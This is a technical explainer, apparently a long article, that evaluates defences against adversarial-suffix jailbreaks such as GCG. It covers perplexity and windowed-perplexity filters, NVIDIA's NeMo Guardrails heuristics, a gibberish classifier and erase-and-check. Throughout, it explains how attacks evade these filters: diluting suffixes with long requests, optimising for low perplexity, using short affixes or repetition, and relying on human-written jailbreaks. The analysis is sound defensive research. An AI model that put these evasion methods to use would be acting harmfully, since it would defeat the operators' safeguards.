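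They trained the classifier on half of the attacks and 70% of the ordinary prompts, then split the rest equally between validation and test sets. To set the score above which the classifier flags a prompt, they picked the value with the highest F2 on the validation set.

F2 is easier to interpret when written in counts. If a filter catches C attacks, misses M and raises F false alarms,

F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + F)

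so one missed attack costs as much as four false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas chose this kind of score because attacks made up less than 1% of their prompts. They add that the right weighting depends on what each kind of error costs, which prompts the operator expects, and how well the chatbot can defend itself without the filter.

### Results

The classifier did better than either of the two perplexity thresholds tested. The best single threshold on this measure was 997, practically the same as the 1,000 in the table.

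| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

These scores imply that the classifier raised exactly one false alarm among some 26,000 harmless test prompts. It caught 355 GCG prompts in the test set and missed 4. Given those counts, more than one false alarm would have lowered the 99.1%, and zero false alarms would have raised the 94.2%.

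The threshold of 400 must have caught nearly all of the GCG prompts, since few scored below it. Its F2 score then implies about 260 false alarms, or 1% of the harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 1,000 avoided most of these but missed up to a tenth of the GCG prompts. Adding prompt length avoided most of the false alarms while still catching nearly all of the GCG prompts, at least on these seven datasets. Live traffic may contain other kinds of prompts.

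The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. In the replication by *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, most of these jailbreaks had perplexities between 20 and 60 and lengths between 50 and 1,200 tokens, much like ordinary prompts on both measures. A perplexity filter also flagged none of the 3,000 attempts at newer, handwritten-style semantic jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026).

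The overall F2 of 94.2% therefore depends heavily on the test set containing few human-written jailbreaks. If it had contained as many of these as GCG prompts, and the classifier had still missed them all, its F2 would have been about 55%.

Alon and Kamfonas write that all the missed attacks were human-written, but their table also lists four missed GCG prompts. The discrepancy is small, since the classifier caught 98.9% of the GCG prompts they counted as attacks. Still, detection was imperfect even for the only attack method the classifier was trained on.

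### Limits of the test

The GCG prompts in the training and test sets came from the same search program, run with the same settings against the same model. Alon and Kamfonas also do not mention keeping all the prompts for one request in the same set, so the classifier may have trained on some of the requests in the test set. It received only the perplexity and length of each prompt, so it could not memorise the wording of the requests. But it could learn the narrow range of lengths that this setup produces, and other attacks may fall outside that range.

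Attacks other than GCG also produce high-perplexity text. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google's researchers tested a perplexity filter on Beam Search, another search method that produces gibberish. In their tests, the attacker hides instructions in an email that an AI assistant reads. The filter caught 75% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash without flagging any harmless emails, and 68% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro with a false-positive rate of 1%. It did poorly against readable attacks.

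Alon and Kamfonas treat the prompts with strings of exclamation marks inconsistently. They set these prompts aside because the strings had not bypassed the model's safeguards in their tests. But they had chosen to label prompts by intent, not success, and each of these prompts contains a harmful request. Their table counts the 10 such prompts in the test set as correctly ignored. Counting them as missed attacks lowers the detection rate for machine-made prompts from 98.9% to 96.2%.

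They could reasonably be left out, since a suffix detector isn't meant to catch harmful requests whose suffix has no effect. But their perplexities, all below 18, show a weakness in the measure. After a few repetitions, a language model gives further repetition a high probability, so repeated text has low perplexity even if it is meaningless. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last token of each Wikipedia text 12 times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 35.

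No attacker in the study tried to get past the filter, so the results apply to what Carlini and Wagner call a zero-knowledge attacker. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that a search that also aimed for low perplexity would probably produce lower scores. They also mention work from 2020 that used GPT-2's perplexity to make adversarial examples more fluent, though for attacks on grammar-analysis programs. They defend their simpler test by arguing that some real attackers will have similarly modest computing budgets. That is reasonable for attackers who run published code unchanged, but an operator can learn little from the test about attackers who modify the code.

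A long request can hide an adversarial suffix even when the suffix is unchanged. In the formula above, a 100-token request with the same suffix lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt from 1,730 to about 55, which is typical of ordinary text. The data in *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, which include GCG prompts of up to almost 2,000 tokens, show the same effect. At lengths near 1,000 tokens, prompts with an adversarial suffix became hard to tell apart from prompts without one. Using length as an input helps a classifier clear short harmless prompts, but it cannot recover the suffix's signal once averaging over a long prompt has removed it.

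## Windowed perplexity and the cost in harmless prompts

A filter can find a suffix in a long prompt by scoring short stretches separately and using the highest score. Jain and colleagues published a test of such a filter in September 2023. The filter caught nearly every GCG prompt and most of the prompts from an attacker who knew about perplexity filters, a case that Alon and Kamfonas had not tested. But it also flagged about one in eleven harmless prompts.

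### Dilution

When a filter averages surprise over a whole prompt, the ordinary text lowers the average and makes the suffix harder to detect. Suppose each token of a request has a surprise of 3 nats (units of surprise based on the natural logarithm), and each of the 20 tokens of a suffix has a surprise of 9 nats.

| Request | Total surprise with the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Perplexity of ten suffix tokens |
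|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 60 + 180 = 240 | exp(240/40) ≈ 403 | exp(90/10) ≈ 8,103 |
| 180 tokens | 540 + 180 = 720 | exp(720/200) ≈ 37 | exp(90/10) ≈ 8,103 |

Either request would have a perplexity of exp(3) ≈ 20 without the suffix. A filter with a threshold of 200 would catch the suffix after the short request but miss it after the long one. The score for ten suffix tokens is the same in both cases.

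A windowed filter cuts the prompt into windows of w tokens, computes the perplexity of each, and keeps the highest:

WPP(x) = maxₖ exp( −(1/w) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over the w tokens of window k. Each token's probability still depends on all the text before it, including text outside the window. If the chatbot's own model does the scoring, the filter may need no extra computation, because, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out, the model computes these probabilities anyway.

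Windows solve the dilution problem, but they don't help with fluent suffixes. In the earlier dinner request example, the off-topic sentence about a ferry had 10 tokens and a total surprise of 35. A window that covers exactly this sentence has a perplexity of exp(3.5) ≈ 33, which is normal for English.

A window can also dilute an affix that is shorter than the window or straddles two windows. This table uses the same surprises as before, with ten-token windows laid end to end. It shows the highest perplexity of any window when the affix is placed where the filter can detect it most easily and least easily.

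| Length of the affix | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 8,103 | 8,103 |
| 10 tokens | 8,103 | 403 |
| 5 tokens | 403 | 122 |

A 20-token affix always fills at least one window completely. A 10-token affix may fall half in one window and half in the next, and a 5-token affix always shares its window with ordinary text. Overlapping windows, one starting at every token, would always give the figure for the best alignment of window and affix.

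Taking the maximum also produces more false alarms, because each window of a harmless prompt is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each window had a 1% chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, the filter would flag 1% of one-window prompts but 18% of 20-window prompts. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher threshold than a plain one. It is also most likely to flag harmless prompts when they are long, whereas the plain filter of Alon and Kamfonas had most trouble with short ones.

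### The threshold and the first results

Jain and colleagues tested a plain filter and a windowed one on five small open chat models: Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B, Falcon-7B-Instruct, ChatGLM-6B and MPT-7B-Chat. They used windows of ten tokens.

Both thresholds came from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that the researchers also used for the attacks. The plain filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any request without a suffix, and the windowed filter's was the highest perplexity of any window in those requests.

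The rule deliberately lets plain harmful requests through because these filters are meant to catch suffixes, and the model is supposed to refuse such requests itself. It also makes the results easy to interpret, since an AdvBench request can only trip the filter because of what the attacker added. The drawback is that the request with the highest perplexity sets the threshold, regardless of how the other requests or any harmless prompts score.

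The windowed perplexity filter stopped every GCG prompt on all five models. The plain filter let through 1% on ChatGLM and none on the others.

How much blocking the suffixes protects a model depends on how often it answers harmful requests without them. Vicuna answered 79% of the requests with a GCG suffix and 5% without one, so blocking the suffixes removed nearly all of the danger. Guanaco answered 96% with a suffix and 31% without. Falcon answered 70% with a suffix and 78% without, so an attacker would have succeeded more often without one. The researchers had optimised the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, which may be why they didn't help against Falcon.

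These success rates are rough. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This measure counts a useless answer as a success and a harmful answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of matching a crude proxy that later work has largely replaced with judgements by another language model.

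### An attacker who also aims for low perplexity

Jain and colleagues simulated an adaptive attack by changing the GCG search to aim for low perplexity as well as a compliant answer. They tried several weightings of the two goals and measured the attack's success on 100 AdvBench requests.

In this test, even a modest emphasis on low perplexity got almost all of the attacks past the plain filter. With the same emphasis, the windowed filter let through only about 20%. The difference makes sense because an attacker can pass the plain filter with a suffix whose perplexity is low on average, and the request itself helps lower that average. To pass the windowed filter, the attacker has to avoid high perplexity in every stretch of ten tokens.

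The attack also became weaker. At the balance where 20% passed the windowed filter, it was about as effective as sending the requests with no suffix. With more emphasis on low perplexity, the suffixes made the requests less effective.

The researchers then kept that balance and varied the length of the affix, because a shorter affix is harder to isolate in a window. The last column is the product of the two rates, which estimates how often an attack would both pass the filter and succeed.

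| Length of the affix | Attack success | Passed the windowed filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

The products are only rough estimates, because they assume that passing the filter and getting an answer are independent. If the most readable affixes were also the weakest, the true figures would be lower.

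The attacker got the best result on both measures with ten tokens. It is surprising that a shorter affix can be stronger, because Wallace and colleagues found in 2019 that longer triggers were more effective. Jain and colleagues, discussing text attacks in general, offer an explanation. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by the size of the vocabulary, but the attacker can make only a fixed number of attempts. A longer affix may therefore allow a better solution but make the search less likely to find it.

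The low pass rates overstate the protection against an attacker who has a copy of the filter. They can check each affix before using it, and at a pass rate of 32% they would need to make about three to get one through. An attacker without a copy has to test affixes by sending prompts, which an operator can notice.

The defender has to choose a window length without knowing the length of the affix. Jain and colleagues tried windows of 2 to 20 tokens and found that ten worked best on average across the three affix lengths, but the results depended heavily on both window and affix length. Google's researchers later got their best results with 20 tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested suffixes that were mostly fluent and found that the best length was 1, 10 or 15 tokens, depending on the model.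 Windowed perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.91 in their test. Whole-prompt perplexity stayed near 0.5, as intended, because they had chosen harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of the fluent attacks.

### False alarms

Jain and colleagues measured false alarms on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions used to compare chat models. They report how many prompts passed each filter, and the fraction that did not pass is the false-positive rate.

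| Model | Flagged by the plain filter | Flagged by the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| **Average** | 6.3% | 8.9% |

All of these flagged prompts scored higher than any AdvBench request. Ordinary instructions are evidently more varied than AdvBench requests, so a threshold high enough to pass every AdvBench request can still be too low for normal use.

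The windowed filter flagged more than six times as many prompts on Guanaco as on ChatGLM, although all five models scored the same instructions. Part of the difference must come from the probabilities the models assign, and part from the threshold, which a single unusual window can raise. A raised threshold could also explain why the windowed filter flagged fewer prompts than the plain one on ChatGLM and MPT.

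Alon and Kamfonas had a far lower false-positive rate, about 1% with a plain threshold of 400, but they used a different scoring model, different harmless prompts and a different rule for setting the threshold. Jain and colleagues could perhaps have raised their thresholds and still caught nearly all of the unmodified GCG prompts, but this would also have let more of the adaptive attacks through, so their false-positive rate and the result of their adaptive test should be considered together.

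Setting the threshold on harmless text can give much lower false-positive rates if that text is all of one kind. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, where the harmless prompts are emails, a filter with 20-token windows caught 81% of attacks with practically no false positives, and about 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

The same researchers did not get such high detection rates in their main tests on Gemini 2.0. Beam Search, the attack that produces gibberish, succeeded 97.8% of the time against a perplexity filter, even though it had not been adapted to the filter. Dilution may partly explain this. The Beam Search example from Gemini 2.0 is a long readable passage with a short run of gibberish at the end, so a filter that averaged perplexity over the whole email could easily miss it.

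*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes a different problem with taking a maximum. It compared the perplexity of 21 prompts before and after BEAST, an attack designed to keep its suffixes fluent. The attack raised the average perplexity in 9 of the prompts but the maximum in only 2, presumably because the other 19 already contained something at least as surprising as the suffix. Both measures varied so much from prompt to prompt that any threshold would have produced many false alarms or many missed attacks.

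### What to do with flagged prompts

Jain and colleagues call their filter heavy-handed and say that rejecting one in ten ordinary requests would be untenable. Since attacks are rare in normal traffic, most of the people it turned away would be harmless users. The researchers suggest checking or treating flagged prompts further instead of rejecting them, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

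One treatment they tested is paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the chatbot. The rewrite usually keeps the request but loses the exact tokens of the suffix. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to each model's rate without a suffix. Paraphrasing gives little protection when the model would answer the harmful request anyway. Alpaca-7B answered 95% of harmful requests with no suffix, and attacks on it still succeeded 88% of the time after paraphrasing.

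Paraphrasing every prompt made the answers to harmless instructions worse, by roughly 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. If an operator paraphrased only the flagged prompts, a filter with an 8.9% false-positive rate would leave about nine in ten harmless prompts unchanged, and the rest would get slightly worse answers instead of being rejected. This is a much better use of such a filter than rejecting every flagged prompt, but it still depends on the filter flagging the attack.

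A milder treatment is to split some of the prompt's tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The text stays the same, but the model no longer receives the exact tokens the search selected. This lowered the success rate of GCG attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, a much smaller effect than paraphrasing had. It also raised the rate at which Vicuna answered harmful requests that had no suffix, from 6% to 11%.

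### Why text seemed harder to attack than images

The defense did better in the adaptive test than experience with images would suggest. Attackers had broken detectors for doctored images even without access to them. Jain and colleagues expected an image attack to easily evade a detector and fool the classifier at the same time. They give two reasons why text might be different.

The first is that text is discrete. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient shows which direction helps, so a single gradient calculation can be enough to fool an image classifier. An attacker can only change a token by replacing it with another, and the gradient is poor at predicting the effect of a replacement, so the search has to test many of them. The GCG attacks in this study were allotted 513,000 model evaluations. The researchers estimate that such attacks take 100,000 to a million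 times as much computation as attacks on images.

Second, an attacker has less to adjust in an affix than in an image. An image has many thousands of pixel values, while a 20-token suffix has only 20 tokens. Some change to an image usually serves both goals, but in a short suffix, a token that makes the text more readable may take the place of one that made the model comply.

Jain and colleagues argue from this that a defence can be worth having even if it can be broken in principle, provided it makes attacks take much more computation. They left open how long this would last, writing that the weakness of text optimisers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

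Searching over discrete text remained difficult after 2023. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random, and they describe gradient-based methods as less effective on text than on images.

Jain and colleagues observed a conflict between low perplexity and attack success, but they tested only one search method, with one budget and one way of combining the two goals. The search rarely found a suffix that was both readable and effective, but such suffixes may still exist. By the rough estimate given earlier, there are about 10²⁶ fluent strings of 20 tokens, and the search examined a tiny fraction of them.

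In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo had already warned against this kind of inference in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They showed that brute force could find adversarial inputs where the text attacks of the time had failed, and concluded that a failed attack does not prove that a model is safe. They also conjectured that better text attacks would give attackers as much control as they already had with images.

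Attack methods also changed in response to filters. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) observes that perplexity filters had in effect made low perplexity a requirement for attacks, and that many methods were already designed to produce fluent text. Some of these write a readable suffix one token at a time, or train a second model to write it, instead of starting from gibberish and trying to make it more fluent, so the 2023 result provides little evidence about them.

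An attacker also does not have to use an optimiser. Rando and colleagues note that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, who use role-play, long conversations and persuasion. Perplexity filters and the difficulty of optimising text do little to stop them.

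## A filter in use at the start and end of prompts

NVIDIA offers a filter similar to the perplexity research prototypes of 2023 in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for putting checks (called rails) around a chatbot. The filter scores the beginning and end of each prompt and, by NVIDIA's own count, flags 1 in 2,500 harmless prompts. The same rail also includes a length check, which raises far more false alarms.

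### The prefix and suffix check

According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the toolkit's current documentation, the first check uses GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of a prompt's prefix and suffix, and flags the prompt if either score is above 1,845.65. It examines only prompts of more than 20 words, where a word is any string between spaces. The documentation does not state how many words the check scores at each end.

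A long request can't dilute a suffix's score if the filter scores the suffix separately. The filter also computes only two scores per prompt, so it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm than a windowed filter.

Ordinary words in the scored stretch can still hide a short affix by lowering the stretch's perplexity. With the surprises from the earlier example (3 nats per ordinary token and 9 per suffix token), the affix would have to fill about three-quarters of the stretch to push the stretch's perplexity above 1,845.65. A lower threshold would catch shorter affixes but flag more harmless prompts.

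NVIDIA's code reference, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, describes a perplexity function that takes a single string. The filter therefore seems to score the suffix without the request in front of it. This score measures how improbable the suffix's text is, but not whether it is relevant to the request, so the off-topic sentence about the ferry would pass.

NVIDIA based the threshold on attacks alone. It generated 50 GCG prompts and set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among them, so the filter catches 49 of the 50. This 98% follows from how NVIDIA chose the threshold and doesn't measure how well the filter catches new attacks. The 50 scores divide the range of possible perplexities into 51 gaps, and a new prompt from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of the gaps are below the threshold, so the filter should miss about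 2 in 51 new GCG prompts, or 4%.

The false-positive rate was 0.04% on harmless prompts from several public datasets, including 1,000 from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions and answers. The high threshold helps explain this low rate, since even the short texts that Wang and colleagues scored mostly had perplexities below 1,000. The check skips prompts of 20 words or fewer, so if NVIDIA's harmless prompts included any that short, the rate among the prompts it examines would be higher.

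### The length check

The second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. Unlike the first, it catches long prompts that are easy to predict. If we count length in characters, a GCG prompt with 250 characters and a perplexity of 1,730 scores 0.14, while a role-play story with 3,000 characters and a perplexity of 25 scores 120. The check would also flag a pasted contract with the same length and perplexity as the story.

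The threshold is the average score of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data. A few very high scores raise this average well above the median, so most jailbreaks score below the threshold.

| Score (length ÷ perplexity) | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter, below | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| Highest quarter, above | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

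At the default threshold, the check catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of the harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold to 12.90 would catch three-quarters of the jailbreaks but, judging by the table, would also flag between a quarter and half of the harmless prompts. Since the highest-scoring prompt is harmless, no threshold can catch any jailbreaks without also flagging at least one harmless prompt.

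NVIDIA inspected the false positives by hand and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot. It considers the check generally safe for simple question answering, where users have little reason to send prompts like these.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. Jain and colleagues tested a windowed filter that had an 8.9% false-positive rate. A filter with that rate would flag about 8,900 harmless prompts. Even if it caught every attack, only 100 of its roughly 9,000 alarms, or 1.1%, would be real. The table repeats the calculation with NVIDIA's own rates.

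| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity, assuming perfect detection | 100 | 8,891 | 1.1% |
| NVIDIA's prefix and suffix check | 98 | 40 | 71% |
| NVIDIA's length check | 31 | 7,433 | 0.4% |

The second row assumes that all the attacks are GCG prompts, and the third that they resemble the mixed jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data.

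The rail in NVIDIA's example configuration runs both checks, and either one can flag a prompt. Together they would flag between 7,433 and 7,473 harmless prompts. If the attacks were all GCG prompts, the length check would catch almost no additional attacks but would reduce the share of flagged prompts that are attacks from 71% to 1.3%. An operator who is mainly worried about gibberish affixes would do better to raise the length threshold until that check rarely flags a prompt.

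In general, if a share π of prompts are attacks, and a filter has a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f,

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are rare and the filter catches nearly all of them, half of its alarms are real if the false-positive rate f is about equal to the share of prompts that are attacks, π. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, a filter therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, four out of five alarms would be false even with the prefix and suffix check.

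The 0.04% false alarm rate may also be an underestimate for many chatbots. NVIDIA warns that both checks are meant for English and will flag significantly more harmless text in other languages, and more code, but gives no figures. Suppose that 5% of the harmless prompts were code or in another language, and that the prefix and suffix check flagged a tenth of those. It would flag about 540 harmless prompts instead of 40, and the share of flagged prompts that were real attacks would fall from 71% to about 15%.

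The effect would differ between languages. Chinese and Japanese don't normally put spaces between words, so a long prompt in either language could count as fewer than 20 words and escape the prefix and suffix check. NVIDIA's warning is also harder to explain for the length check, because high perplexity lowers a prompt's score on that check. Long, repetitive code, for example, could score high because repetition lowers perplexity.

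### The newer classifier

NVIDIA still offers both heuristics, with the same default thresholds as those given in *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, its tutorial for version 0.14.0. One of the toolkit's two engines, IORails, doesn't support the heuristics, and a configuration that uses them runs by default on the other engine, LLMRails.

NVIDIA now offers a trained classifier alongside the heuristics, and both engines support it. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) describes how it works. An embedding model turns the prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, classifies the prompt from those numbers. The researchers tested the classifier on three sets of prompts.

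| Test set | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of their own data | 78.1% | 0.92% |
| ToxicChat | 18.7% | 0.24% |
| JailbreakHub | 95.7% | 0.42% |

The JailbreakHub result may be too favourable, because the largest part of the training data came from the same research project. The classifier missed four out of five jailbreaks in ToxicChat, a more independent test, though the researchers found that some of ToxicChat's labels were wrong.

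People had shared most of the training jailbreaks online, and some came from two automated methods, AutoDAN and TAP. None of the listed sources was a GCG dataset. Galinkin and Sablotny also don't compare the classifier with the perplexity heuristics, so their results don't justify dropping the check for gibberish prefixes and suffixes.

Independent work has examined other parts of the toolkit. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) tested NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini judging each prompt, and *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) used the newer classifier as its jailbreak baseline. The detection and false-positive rates given here for the heuristics come from NVIDIA.

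### A trained gibberish detector

LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from the security company Protect AI, detects gibberish with a classifier trained to tell meaningful English from nonsense, so it needs neither a perplexity score nor the chatbot's own probabilities. Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner* defines gibberish broadly, including badly ungrammatical sentences and text that looks structured but makes no logical sense. Protect AI warns that the classifier sometimes labels valid text as "mild gibberish", and suggests raising the threshold or changing which labels count.

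Protect AI introduced the scanner in March 2024 after chatbots, including OpenAI's, produced incoherent answers, so it was not originally meant to catch adversarial suffixes. The toolkit's repository is now archived and no longer maintained, according to AppSecSanta's *LLM Guard*, which dates the last release to May 2025.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested the scanner independently. Their attacks added strings to a chatbot's system prompt to make the model state less confidence in its answers, not to jailbreak it. Some strings were jumbles of words, while others read as ordinary language.

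The researchers ran the scanner at its default threshold on prompts containing the readable strings. They tested nine settings, combining three sets of questions with three ways of asking for the model's confidence. They also tested a plain perplexity filter and set its threshold so that it flagged none of the original prompts.

| | Gibberish scanner | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Readable strings caught | 0% in five settings, 20.5% to 37.7% in three, 100% in one | 0% to 74.5% |
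| Harmless prompts flagged | 0% to 12.4% | 0%, by design |
| Jumbled strings caught | Not tested | 86.3% to 100% |

Neither detector was reliable against readable strings. The scanner classified each prompt as a whole, including the system prompt and an example, so its erratic results may be due as much to this surrounding text as to the added strings. Unfortunately, Obadinma and Zhu did not run the scanner on the jumbled strings, where a gibberish detector should do best, so their results don't show whether a trained classifier could match perplexity at detecting GCG suffixes.

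A scanner can reduce the influence of the surrounding text by judging each sentence separately. Guardrails AI, the maker of another toolkit, demonstrates its gibberish classifier this way. Like windowed perplexity, judging sentences separately gives a long harmless prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm.

### What an operator can do with a flag

By default, NeMo Guardrails refuses a flagged prompt. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, which includes a GCG-style example, the user receives a short apology and the toolkit never sends the prompt to the chatbot's model. The log shows which rail stopped the prompt. In the example with 100 attacks, refusing every prompt that the prefix and suffix check flags would turn away 40 harmless prompts, a number many operators could accept. Adding the length check would turn away more than 7,400.

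Paraphrasing the flagged prompt, which Jain and colleagues tested, is less drastic, because a harmless user still gets an answer.

An operator can also send flagged prompts to a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Suppose the guard model detects 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts. Of the 8,991 prompts flagged by the windowed filter, it would flag 90 attacks and about 178 harmless prompts. The share of real alarms would rise from 1.1% to 34%, and the guard model would have to process only 9% of the traffic. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a prompt full of unusual code might cause errors in both. The guard model never receives the attacks that the filter misses, so the filter's threshold should be lower than it would be if every flag led to a refusal.

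General-purpose language models can be poor at detecting adversarial prompts. When Galinkin and Sablotny asked GPT-3.5 to detect jailbreaks, it flagged 34% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 72% of those in JailbreakHub. Obadinma and Zhu asked GPT-4 to look for gibberish or attempts to manipulate confidence in another set of prompts with readable strings. GPT-4 caught at most 24% of these prompts in any setting and flagged up to 19% of harmless prompts. Both models are old, but an operator should still measure a guard model's false alarms before relying on it.

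The mildest response is to answer the prompt and record the flag against the user's account. At a false-positive rate of 0.04%, a harmless user who sends 100 prompts has about a 4% chance of at least one flag and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of three or more. At 8.9%, nearly every such user would be flagged at least once. These figures hold only if the flags are independent, which they often won't be. Someone who regularly pastes in code or writes in German could collect many flags for the same innocent reason, so an operator should read the flagged prompts before acting against the account.

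NVIDIA recommends the heuristics as a fast, cheap alternative to having a language model check every prompt. In its tests, they took an average of 0.12 to 0.16 seconds on a graphics processor but 2 to 3 seconds on an ordinary processor, the code's default. The GPT-4o mini check in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* took about one second, though on different prompts and hardware. Without a graphics processor, the heuristics may therefore be cheaper than a language model check but no faster.

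If the toolkit can't reach the detector, it logs the failure and lets the prompt through, without telling the user or the application. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the detector and to add other rails that don't depend on an outside service. Without monitoring, a period with no alarms could mean that nobody attacked or that the filter was down.

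## Erasing or cutting out the part that does not belong

Perplexity filters measure how odd a prompt's text is. Other defences try to remove the affix and examine the remaining request. They rely on the affix being irrelevant, so the request still makes sense without it. A safety filter or the chatbot itself then has a better chance of recognising the request as harmful.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, a procedure that looks for the right cut by trying each one in turn. It runs a safety filter, a program that labels text as harmful or safe, on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, erase-and-check flags the prompt.

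In this example, the request is "Write a phishing email", each word counts as one token, and the squares stand for a three-token suffix. The maximum d is 4, and the filter's labels are invented.

| Tokens erased | Text the filter receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write a phishing email ■ ■ ■ | Safe |
| 1 | Write a phishing email ■ ■ | Safe |
| 2 | Write a phishing email ■ | Safe |
| 3 | Write a phishing email | Harmful |
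| 4 | Write a phishing | Safe |

In the first three rows, the suffix makes the filter miss the harmful request. The fourth row has no suffix left, so the filter labels the request harmful, and one such label is enough to flag the whole prompt.

The guarantee follows from that fourth row. Let q be the request and s a suffix of at most d tokens. Let H(q) be 1 if the filter labels q harmful and 0 if not, and let EC be 1 if erase-and-check flags a prompt and 0 if not. Erasing exactly as many tokens as s contains leaves q, so

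EC(q + s) ≥ H(q)

Averaging over a set of harmful requests gives the theorem that Kumar and colleagues state:

E[EC(q + s)] ≥ E[H(q)] for every s of at most d tokens

Adding suffixes can't lower erase-and-check's detection rate below the filter's detection rate on the same requests without suffixes. If the filter's answers are partly random, the same argument holds for the probability that it labels a request harmful.

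The proof doesn't depend on what the suffix contains, so it covers gibberish, fluent text, suffixes that fit the request perfectly, and suffixes that nobody has invented yet. It holds even against an attacker who has a copy of the filter. Erase-and-check only requires that removing the suffix leave the harmful request intact. The guarantee lapses if the suffix is longer than d tokens or if the attacker also rewords the request. It also doesn't cover the jailbreaks, noted in *Breaking the Assumptions*, for which no erasure leaves a bare harmful request.

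### How much the guarantee is worth

The guarantee covers only requests that the filter recognises as harmful when nothing has been added to them. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench requests. They asked Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, whether each text was harmful, and it recognised 92% of 520 bare requests. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, on 400 of the requests and an equal number of harmless prompts. It recognised all of the 120 requests they had held back.

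These two figures, 92% and 100%, are the certified accuracies of erase-and-check. Kumar and colleagues calculated them without running any attacks, and they are the same for every d. But they apply only to requests like those in AdvBench. The 120 test requests came from the same collection as the training requests, and even a perfect score on 120 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. If the filter misses a harmful request that is unlike anything in AdvBench, erase-and-check may miss it too.

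Even a filter this accurate needs the erasing, because attackers can design a suffix to fool the filter too. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter, 12-token suffixes reduced its detection rate to zero.

Erasing gives the filter more chances to make a mistake on harmless prompts. When d is 20, it labels up to 21 texts per prompt, and a single wrong label causes a false alarm. Some shortened sentences also sound more harmful than the originals. For example, "How do I steal the show at a wedding?" becomes "How do I steal" after a few erasures. To address this, Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a text was too short, incomplete or unclear, and trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts labelled as safe.

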